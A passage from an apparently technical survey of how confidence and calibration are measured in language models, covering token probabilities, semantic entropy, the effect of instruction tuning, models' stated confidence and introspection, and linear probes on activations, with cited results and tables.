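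The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to get lower scores. A sentence of seven tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.48, even if the model never comes close to stating a different fact. Researchers often average the log probabilities instead of adding them. This removes the penalty for length, but it has little theoretical justification.

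Averaging does not correct for the way an answer's probability is split among different wordings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3, "The capital is Paris" 0.2 and "Rome" 0.1. The most probable text has a probability of only 0.4, although the three wordings that answer Paris add up to 0.9.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured confidence in 23 open-weight models and model variants in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the answer letters were the best-calibrated of the signals they compared, with an average error of 0.11. For questions without answer options, they had to use the average probability of the generated tokens, and the error for a group of instruction-tuned models was 0.537. They concluded that this average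 reflects the text's fluency more than its correctness.

Repeated sampling avoids the problem by counting answers instead of multiplying token probabilities. Terranova and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence, so if seven of the ten answers matched, the confidence was 0.7. This was the second-best method on multiple-choice questions. They could use it with GPT-4 because it doesn't need log probabilities. With free-text answers, though, someone has to decide which ones count as the same.

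### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) automated that decision in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another run might give a different answer. Their method has three steps.

1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. It also answers once at a temperature of 0.1, and this is the answer whose correctness the researchers try to predict.
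2. A second model, GPT-3.5, groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group.
3. The researchers add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

In symbols, for a question x and groups of meaning c,

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

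where s is a single worded answer. If the token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version replaces P(c | x) with the share of the samples in each group. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the cancer drug sotorasib, whose target a model sometimes names correctly as KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly as KRAS G12D. If seven of ten answers named the first and three the second, the entropy would be 0.61. If all ten named the first in ten different wordings, the entropy would be 0, although an entropy computed over the exact texts would be 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples.

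Across 30 combinations of six open-weight chat models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a linear probe on the last layer's activations. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested gpt-4-0613, using the discrete version because GPT-4's API did not return probabilities at the time. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy over these answers and the original claim was a better indicator of false claims than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. This is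 direct evidence, though from a small sample, that the variation in GPT-4's answers carried information about its errors.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception learned from its training text. It can also group answers incorrectly. When Llama 2 70B answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated the answers as different and indicated uncertainty. It also does not distinguish missing knowledge from several right answers, such as the prime numbers under 10.

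*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by researchers at Apple, tested whether confidence based on sampling is also calibrated. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the confidence. In more than 650 experiments with open-weight models on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Models with post-training were often overconfident.

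Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics problems, sometimes by making the model underconfident. When a pretrained model reasoned before answering school mathematics problems, its most common answer was almost always right, even though that answer often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. The spread of sampled answers can therefore overstate a model's chance of error as well as understate it.

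These results are compatible with the AUROC of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues found for chat models, since an overconfident model can still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

### The effect of post-training on answer probabilities

OpenAI published its before-and-after comparison for only one model. In 2026 several groups ran the same comparison on open-weight models, for which developers release both a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned one. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs on MMLU. They ran each tuned model with and without the markers that divide a conversation into turns, to separate the effect of training from that of the chat format. Like OpenAI, they counted all four answer options.

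| Calibration error on MMLU | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning increased calibration error by 0.131 and accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The chat format added another 0.027 to the error and 1.1 percentage points to accuracy. All six pairs changed in the same direction as GPT-4, and in each family the larger model ended up better calibrated than the smaller one.

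The comparison by Proskurina and colleagues bears more directly on alternatives, because it includes the entropy over the answer options. These are their results for MMLU, before and after instruction tuning:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8 → 71.7 | 0.430 → 0.131 | 0.044 → 0.213 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 → 59.7 | 0.680 → 0.328 | 0.012 → 0.223 |
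| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.608 → 0.457 | 0.005 → 0.059 |

An entropy of 0.430 corresponds, for example, to a probability of 0.85 for one option and 0.05 for each of the other three. At 0.131, the first option has about 0.97 and the others about 0.01 each. Tuning Qwen2.5 7B therefore removed most of the probability from the alternatives without changing its accuracy. When a tuned model gives an alternative a low probability, that is weak evidence that the model has ruled it out.

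Tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of pretrained and tuned models on sorting users' requests by purpose. The tuned model was better calibrated in three pairs, including Qwen2.5 7B, whose error fell from 0.173 to 0.066, although tuning had made the same model much worse on MMLU. The study used an approximate measure of confidence for free text. Pretrained models may also do badly when given instructions without solved examples, which would leave more room for improvement.

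Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally made probabilities and repeated samples worse calibrated but better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Calibration also depends on the kind of post-training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on Qwen3 4B using identical data. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, gave well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning made calibration worse, and so did direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise compared three related versions of Mistral 7B and found that the one trained on preferences was clearly miscalibrated, while the pretrained and supervised versions were better calibrated.

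Suppose one answer is right 70% of the time and another is right 30% of the time, and the model earns 1 point for a right answer. If it gives the answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, it earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average. If it always gives the first, it earns 0.70. Reinforcement learning therefore favours a probability of 1 for the first answer. Training on text prediction favours probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, because it penalises the model heavily when the text contains an answer to which the model gave a very low probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback probably concentrated GPT-4's probabilities on fewer answers in a similar way.

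### From probabilities to a state inside the model

Like a probe's output, a probability can predict whether an answer is right even if the model never uses it. A fact that appears thousands of times in the training text will usually get a high probability and will usually be right, without the network ever assessing its answer. The network also computes its output distribution at the end of each step, and the software passes back only the chosen token. Once GPT-4 has written "19" and has to stop or continue with "or 15", it no longer has access to the probability of 0.117 it gave to 15. Only the activations that led to that figure could still influence what comes next.

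The runner-up's probability, 0.117, is just as hard to interpret. It might come from the bitwise rule or from the repetition common in number lists. It might also include replies that begin with 15 for another reason, such as "15 is the last number given, so the next is 19". Researchers could test for the effect of repetition with other sequences that end in 15 but have no permitted rule that gives 15 again. If 15 got the same probability there, the bitwise rule would not be needed to explain the 0.117.

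Nevertheless, a distribution that matches accuracy over thousands of questions cannot arise by chance. Something in the network has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it cannot. Nakkiran and colleagues make this argument more precise. Suppose a pretrained model is right on only 60% of the questions where it puts 70% of its probability on one meaning. It could predict text better by lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning whenever its confidence is 70%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment would improve its predictions. They then assume that pretraining finds any helpful adjustment that is easy to learn.

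To make the adjustment, a model must be able to estimate how likely it is to give a certain answer before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by adding a small set of trainable weights to pretrained Qwen2.5 models and training those weights to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The model was better calibrated where this prediction was more accurate. The distribution was hard to predict when the model reasoned step by step, because the answer then depended on reasoning it had not yet done.

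This is good evidence that pretrained models contain information about their own answers before they write them. It is weaker evidence that they use this information, since the researchers had to train extra weights to extract the prediction. The estimate is also about which answer the model will give, so it matches the chance of being right only if the model is calibrated. The theory doesn't cover models trained by reinforcement learning, including the released GPT-4.

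Some evidence suggests that post-training does not erase a model's information about how likely it is to be right. *BaseCal* (2026) recovers calibrated confidence for post-trained models from their hidden states, the activations passed from one layer to the next. If GPT-4 was similar, its hidden states may have contained a better estimate of its chance of being right than its output probabilities did.

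## Confidence as models report it when asked

If a model's hidden states contain a good estimate of whether its answer is right, the simplest way to get that estimate might be to ask for it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), the year before GPT-4's release. They studied Anthropic's own models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters and mostly no post-training.

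### P(True) and P(IK)

To measure P(True), the researchers have a model answer a question, then show it the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). Because the model judges one answer at a time, P(True) doesn't depend on how it split its probability among different wordings of that answer.

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, the largest model was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers overall. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so the model could apparently already distinguish better answers from worse ones, and mainly learned from the examples how to express that difference as a probability.

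Showing the model five of its own sampled answers also clearly improved its judgement on short-answer tasks. For instance, when it had to judge whether James Monroe was the third US president, the prompt also listed Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. A model may therefore make little use of alternatives that exist only as probabilities, and much more use of them once they are written in its input.

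P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers, of the probability that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the network that gives this estimate as a single number. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the whole model to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on mathematical word problems.

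P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%.

P(IK) is closer to a probe than to a self-report, because the model could not produce the number until the researchers trained it to. It can mislead when a question has many right answers. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even if it didn't know what a composite number is.

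### GPT-4's stated certainty and its token probabilities

*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's stated confidence with its output distribution. The researchers used gpt-4-0613, whose log probabilities were available through the API, and five sets of multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and riddles.

The researchers obtained the two measures in separate steps. GPT-4 first answered a question, and they took the rescaled probability of the letter it chose. They call this internal confidence, but it is a property of the output distribution. In a second prompt, they told GPT-4 that "a language model" had been asked the question, showed it the options and the answer, and asked how certain it was of that answer. GPT-4 chose from six levels, which they scored from 1.0 for "very certain" to 0 for "very uncertain".

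They compared the two measures by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n questions without ties, where d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between a question's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose the token probabilities for four questions are 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and the stated certainties are 1.0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The second and third questions swap places between the two rankings, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

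GPT-4's average was 0.42, the highest of the six models tested. These are the results for the OpenAI models:

| Model | CommonsenseQA | QASC | RiddleSense | OpenBookQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

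A correlation of 0.42 means that GPT-4's stated confidence was related to its token probabilities, but the ranking by one measure accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the ranking by the other.

This modest correlation doesn't show that GPT-4 used its own token probabilities. An easy question tends to produce both a high token probability and a confident judgement, even if neither influences the other. The prompt also didn't identify the answer as GPT-4's own, so GPT-4 was judging text as it might judge a student's answer.

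In one case, GPT-4's stated confidence may have been more informative than the probability it gave its answer. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "school" with a probability of 0.99 but then said it was "not certain". The probability may reflect which option the test's author wanted, while the statement may reflect that people meet their friends in different places.

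### The same number on half the questions

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, asked GPT-4 for an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1 in the same reply. They used multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets covering subjects such as law, medicine and physics. GPT-4 gave a score of 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight different scores. By comparison, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B assigned 1,456 different probabilities to its answers.

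GPT-4's scores had an average AUROC of 0.65, which is not much better than chance. The repeated 0.9 explains only part of this. If half the right answers and half the wrong ones got 0.9, a quarter of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer would be ties. A tie counts as half, so ranking the other pairs perfectly would still give an AUROC of 0.875. GPT-4 must also have scored many wrong answers above right ones.

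The researchers tried 24 prompts, including some that let the models reason or choose from verbal categories, and the results hardly changed. They suggest that round figures such as 90% and 100% are common in training text.

Where a model's probabilities were available, they were much more informative than its stated scores. Llama 2 70B's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for its stated scores. For text-davinci-003, the figures were 0.72 and 0.50.

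### Predicting GPT-4's errors with another model

Shrivastava and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's score with the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer to the same question. Llama 2 was less accurate than GPT-4 and sometimes chose a different answer, but the researchers still used its confidence to predict whether GPT-4 was right.

| Score used to predict whether GPT-4 is right | Average AUROC |
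|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 0.650 |
| Llama 2 70B's probability for its own answer | 0.657 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence, with Llama 2 breaking ties | 0.692 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.699 |

Llama 2's probabilities predicted GPT-4's errors about as well as the confidence GPT-4 stated. Llama 2 has no access to GPT-4's activations, so its information about those errors must come from the questions. Some questions are hard for both models, and Llama 2 can be unsure about the ones it can't answer.

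GPT-4 could have achieved an AUROC of 0.65 just by judging how hard each question looked. Its stated confidence also predicted GPT-3.5's errors better than GPT-3.5's own stated confidence did, as we would expect if stated confidence mostly reflects how hard the question is. This weakens the idea that only the model itself has access to its confidence.

GPT-4 may still have had a private estimate of its confidence. Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone, so GPT-4's stated confidence contained information that Llama 2's probabilities did not. That information could be GPT-4's knowledge of its own state, or just a stronger model's better judgement of difficulty.

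To separate self-knowledge from difficulty, researchers can look at questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. Kadavath and colleagues did this with two models of 12 billion parameters that had the same architecture but different training text. They trained each to predict its own P(IK), then compared the averages on questions that only one of them could answer:

| Questions answered correctly by | Model A's average estimate | Model B's average estimate |
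|---|---|---|
| A but not B | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B but not A | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's estimate was about six percentage points higher on the questions it alone could answer. A shared measure of difficulty can't produce this pattern, so part of the estimate was specific to the model. But the effect is small, and each model's estimate still averaged about 0.41 on questions it got wrong and the other got right.

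### Whether a model can predict its own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for private access in GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model to predict a property of its reply to a prompt, such as the reply's second character or whether it would be an even number, then ran the prompt separately to check. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

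Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and other models on the same examples. If the examples were the only source of information, a model should not consistently predict itself better than the other models predict it.

The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. On new kinds of task, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than the other models did, but GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was under one percentage point.

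The predictions also reflected answers the models were less likely to give. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time and "e" 30%. After training, the predictions of GPT-4o and Llama came much closer to this pattern, including for the second and third most likely replies. The training examples contained only the most probable reply, so they gave no information about the others. This is evidence that a model can use information about its alternatives without first writing them down.

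Binder and colleagues call this introspection and suggest it may work by self-simulation, in which the model computes the reply it would give, then computes a property of that reply in later layers. One objection to their online summary, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, was that this needs no self-knowledge. On this view, the model treats "What would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the next country in this list?", and its answers to the two questions tend to match because the same network produces both.

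The researchers reply that self-simulation counts as introspection under their definition, which requires only that a model report facts about itself that another model can't learn from the same training data. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that differences in training data or design could also make a model better at predicting itself than other models are, without any introspection.

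The objection is convincing about the mechanism, since the results don't require a separate part of the network that monitors its answers. But self-simulation would be enough for the confidence account of the missing 15. If GPT-4 can simulate its possible replies to 7, 11, 15, it has information that could determine whether it mentions the second reply. The experiment doesn't show that it does this in ordinary use, because the advantage appeared mainly after fine-tuning. The advantage also disappeared in some tasks. For example, Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from the user.

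### Stated and internal confidence in newer models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison between a model's stated confidence and the probability of its chosen answer, using 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, the models gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10.

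| | Pretrained models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between average scores | 0.26 | −0.005 |
| Average correlation across individual questions | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.19 | 0.29 |

For the first row, the researchers averaged both kinds of confidence for each combination of task, model and prompt, then correlated the averages. The correlation was almost zero for the instruction-tuned models, but their stated confidence could still follow their probabilities on individual questions. For example, a model's stated confidence could average 0.95 in two tasks where its probabilities average 0.97 and 0.90, and still be lower on the questions where its probability is lower. Across individual questions, the correlation was weak but positive, and slightly higher in the tuned models than in the pretrained ones.

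Much of the weakness in the correlation comes from how little the scores vary. After instruction tuning, both the probabilities and the stated scores tend to cluster near their maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel", in which different internal states produce the same number. When the scores varied more, the correlation was higher, but the gaps between the probabilities and the stated scores were also larger.

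Changing the prompt mostly changed how confident the models sounded. Criticism, approval and even irrelevant text raised the stated scores and made them less closely related to the probabilities. Asking the models to give scores that reflected their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

Models' verbal hedges are no more precise than their numerical confidence ratings. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) told 13 models, including GPT-5, to use a hedge such as "I think" or "it is likely" when they were uncertain. They calculated the average consistency of a model's sampled answers when it used each phrase, then used that average to predict the consistency of its answers to other questions. For GPT-5, these predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions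 from a different set.

Most of the models ranked the phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of this stability came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models seem to distinguish hedging from not hedging fairly consistently, but are much less consistent in how they rank one hedge against another. This coarse distinction could be enough to determine whether a model mentions an alternative, although the models here had been prompted to hedge.

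### Reasoning before stating a confidence

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether a model can report its confidence directly or has to explore possible answers first. They used DeepSeek R1-32B, an open-weight model trained to reason before answering, on 270 questions. When the model was about to stop reasoning too early, they made it continue by adding the word "Wait".

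Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80, and longer reasoning raised it further. Confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%.

Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, so some of the improvement might come from solving more problems. The factual questions are a better test because reasoning barely improved accuracy on them. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose from 51% to 53%, while the AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

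Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o mini and had it predict DeepSeek's final answer. The spread of GPT-4o mini's probabilities over the possible answers identified DeepSeek's errors almost as well (AUROC 0.841) as DeepSeek's stated confidence did (0.851). They conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence it can read out directly, and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down.

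That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment shows that the final confidence can be recovered from the written reasoning, but not that it originated there. The researchers had told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and the reasoning includes remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that". GPT-4o mini could pick up the confidence from these remarks, and the remarks could come from a hidden estimate.

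### A missing state or a poor route to words

A model may report its confidence badly because it has no internal estimate, or because it has one that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. For open-weight models, the evidence mostly favours the second explanation. Podolak and Verma also sampled ten answers from DeepSeek to each question without any reasoning, and the semantic entropy of those answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.88. DeepSeek's output distribution therefore contained information about its errors even when its stated confidence was almost useless. In other open models, probes on the activations also distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones much better than the models' stated percentages did.

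But a model may not be able to use the information in its output distribution as an estimate of its confidence. Researchers calculated the semantic entropy from ten separate runs, and no run had access to the others. Perhaps DeepSeek needs to write out alternatives because nothing inside the network summarises them beforehand. Binder and colleagues' results suggest that not all models have this limit, since fine-tuned models could predict their own less likely replies without writing anything first.

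GPT-4's stated confidence carried some information about its probabilities (a correlation of 0.42) and its errors (an AUROC of 0.65). These figures are weak evidence either way about whether GPT-4 has an internal confidence. Question difficulty could account for both, and a model that reports 0.9 half the time could still have a much finer internal estimate.

Most of these studies also asked whether an answer was right, not whether it was the only right one. Podolak and Verma fault models because they may give one answer with 100% confidence in one sample and a different answer with 95% confidence in another. These numbers contradict each other if only one answer can be right. But for the sequence 7, 11, 15, a model could be 95% confident in 19 in one sample and in 15 in another, and be right both times.

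## Probes that read confidence from activations

In open-weight models, a probe on the activations can often separate right answers from wrong ones even when the model's stated confidence is inaccurate. The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers build and test the probe.

### How researchers build a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether the activations of Llama 3.1 8B contain information about whether it will answer a trivia question correctly. They could proceed like this:

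1. They ask the model several thousand questions with known answers and label each question 1 if the reply is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. They choose a token and a layer, such as the last token of the question and layer 16 of 32, and store the activations there. In this model, that gives a list of 4,096 numbers for each question.
3. They fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations.
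4. They test the classifier on new questions, and then on questions about new subjects.

If h is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant, the classifier's estimate that the answer is right is

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Fitting means choosing w and b to make the total penalty over the training questions as small as possible. With y<sub>i</sub> as the label of question i, the penalty is

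$$-\sum_i \bigl[\, y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - \hat{p}_i) \,\bigr]$$

If a probe estimates a probability of 0.83 that an answer is right, its log loss is 0.19 if the answer is right and 1.77 if it is wrong. Training the probe does not change the language model's weights.

The token whose activations a probe reads determines what the probe can predict. At the last token of the question, the model has not yet written anything, so the probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly, as P(IK) does. A probe at the last token of an answer can estimate whether that particular answer is correct.

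The training examples matter too. A model mostly gives right answers to questions it knows and wrong answers to questions it doesn't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that a probe trained on such answers may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer to the question, and be poor at telling apart two answers to the same question. They therefore trained only on questions the model normally got right, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model at a high temperature. They did not test how much difference this made.

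### Controls

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit 2,000 training questions perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its score on new questions is informative. Choosing the best of many probes can inflate that score too. Suppose researchers fit a probe at each of 32 layers and report the best result on 100 test questions, half of which the model answered correctly. With random labels, each probe would average 0.5 accuracy, but the best of the 32 would average about 0.6 if their scores were independent. Researchers can estimate how high a score chance alone can produce by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

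A probe may also detect the topic of a question. For example, a test might have equal numbers of geography and chemistry questions, with the model right on 90% of the geography and 40% of the chemistry. A probe that detects only the subject can predict "right" for geography and "wrong" for chemistry. Its accuracy is 0.75 and its AUROC is 0.77, although it can't distinguish between questions on the same subject. To control for this, researchers can train a second probe on the text alone, using the words in the question or the activations of a different model that reads it. Only the difference in performance between the two probes can reflect something specific to the model under study.

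Another control is to train the probe on one dataset and test it on another. A probe that only separates geography from chemistry won't work on arithmetic. But a failure to transfer is hard to interpret, because a model could also represent its confidence differently in different subjects.

### Accuracy across layers and datasets

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained linear probes at every layer of nine open-weight models, using 16 datasets. The probes predicted whether the next token the model wrote would be right. These are some of the accuracies at the best layer:

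| Model | TriviaQA (facts) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K (school mathematics) | QAMPARI (lists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.716 | 0.625 | 0.444 | 0.634 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.757 | 0.649 | 0.577 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.776 | 0.667 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.760 | 0.709 | 0.550 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.782 | 0.655 | 0.878 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3 14B Instruct | 0.756 | 0.638 | 0.702 | 0.861 |

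Cohen and colleagues compare these scores with 0.5, the accuracy of guessing when right and wrong answers are equally common. Most of the probes did better than that, but not by much. Even at the best layer, the score for Llama 3.2 1B was 0.444, which is worse than guessing and suggests that some of the figures are noisy.

The middle layers were the most informative. In Mistral 7B, layer 17 of 32 had the highest average accuracy, and in the Llama models the best results came from layers between halfway and three-quarters of the way through. Size made little difference, as peak accuracy for the one-billion-parameter model was only about one percentage point below the peaks for the larger pretrained Llama models.

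Cohen and colleagues' best-layer scores only partly support their conclusion that instruction tuning makes uncertainty easier to decode. Averaged over the 16 datasets, tuning raised probe accuracy by about four percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and left it almost unchanged for Qwen3 14B. Tuning usually makes output probabilities worse calibrated, but it didn't remove the information about uncertainty from the activations.

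Most of the probes fell to near chance on datasets they weren't trained on, with exceptions among the mathematics datasets and among the factual recall datasets. The weights of probes trained on different datasets also pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Cohen and colleagues infer that models learn several types of uncertainty. The probes may instead have learned different signs of difficulty, such as the subject of the question in one dataset and the size of the numbers in another. The unrelated directions are weak evidence because weights fitted to limited data are noisy, so even two probes trained on separate halves of one dataset might point in different directions. The poor transfer is better evidence against a single linear confidence signal that works for every subject.

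QAMPARI's questions have several right answers, but the labels recorded only whether the model's next token was right, so a probe trained on those labels doesn't show whether the model represents the other answers.

### The link between a probe's output and the answer

A probe's estimate could come from the same computation that finds the answer or from a separate one that assesses it. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested which, using eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a linear probe to predict the share that were right. The probe used the last layer's activations at the last token of the question.

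The reported score is balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on the model's right answers and its accuracy on the wrong ones. A probe that always guesses "right" scores 0.5, however often the model is right.

| Model and dataset | Model's accuracy | Probe's balanced accuracy | Probe's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.585 | 0.782 | 0.032 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.639 | 0.737 | 0.031 |
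| Llama 3 8B Instruct, MMLU | 0.645 | 0.720 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.651 | 0.704 | 0.040 |
| Llama 2 13B, ARC science questions | 0.729 | 0.501 | 0.103 |

The probes were usually well calibrated but only moderately good at picking out errors, and on one set of science questions the probe for Llama 2 13B was no better than chance.

The researchers then asked each model about a named person or thing and replaced the input for the name with zeros, so that the model could not tell what the question was about. They reran the question many times, each time restoring the original activations at one place in the network. If the probe depends on the answering process, restoring a place should bring back the probability of the right answer, m, and the probe's output, p, in the same proportion:

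$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{zeroed}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{zeroed}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{zeroed}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{zeroed}}}$$

For example, suppose the zeros lower the right answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probe's output from 0.8 to 0.4. If restoring one place raises the probe's output halfway, to 0.6, the answer's probability should also rise halfway, to 0.5.

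For most of the questions, this formula explained more than 60% of the variation in the answer's probability. It did better than a version with the places shuffled in 403 of 414 cases. Switching off whole layers one at a time gave a similar but weaker result. Teplica and colleagues conclude that largely the same parts of the network produce the answer and the confidence. This fits a first-order system, in which confidence is read from the same signal that produces the answer.

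Part of the match could have a simpler cause, because removing a name removes the topic as well as the answer. Even if the probe had learned only how well known the subject is, its confidence would recover when the name was restored. The two measures also sometimes diverged. For the question of who owns Google Street View, restoring the activations at the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the right answer less probable than it had been with the name removed.

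### Answers that the model doesn't write

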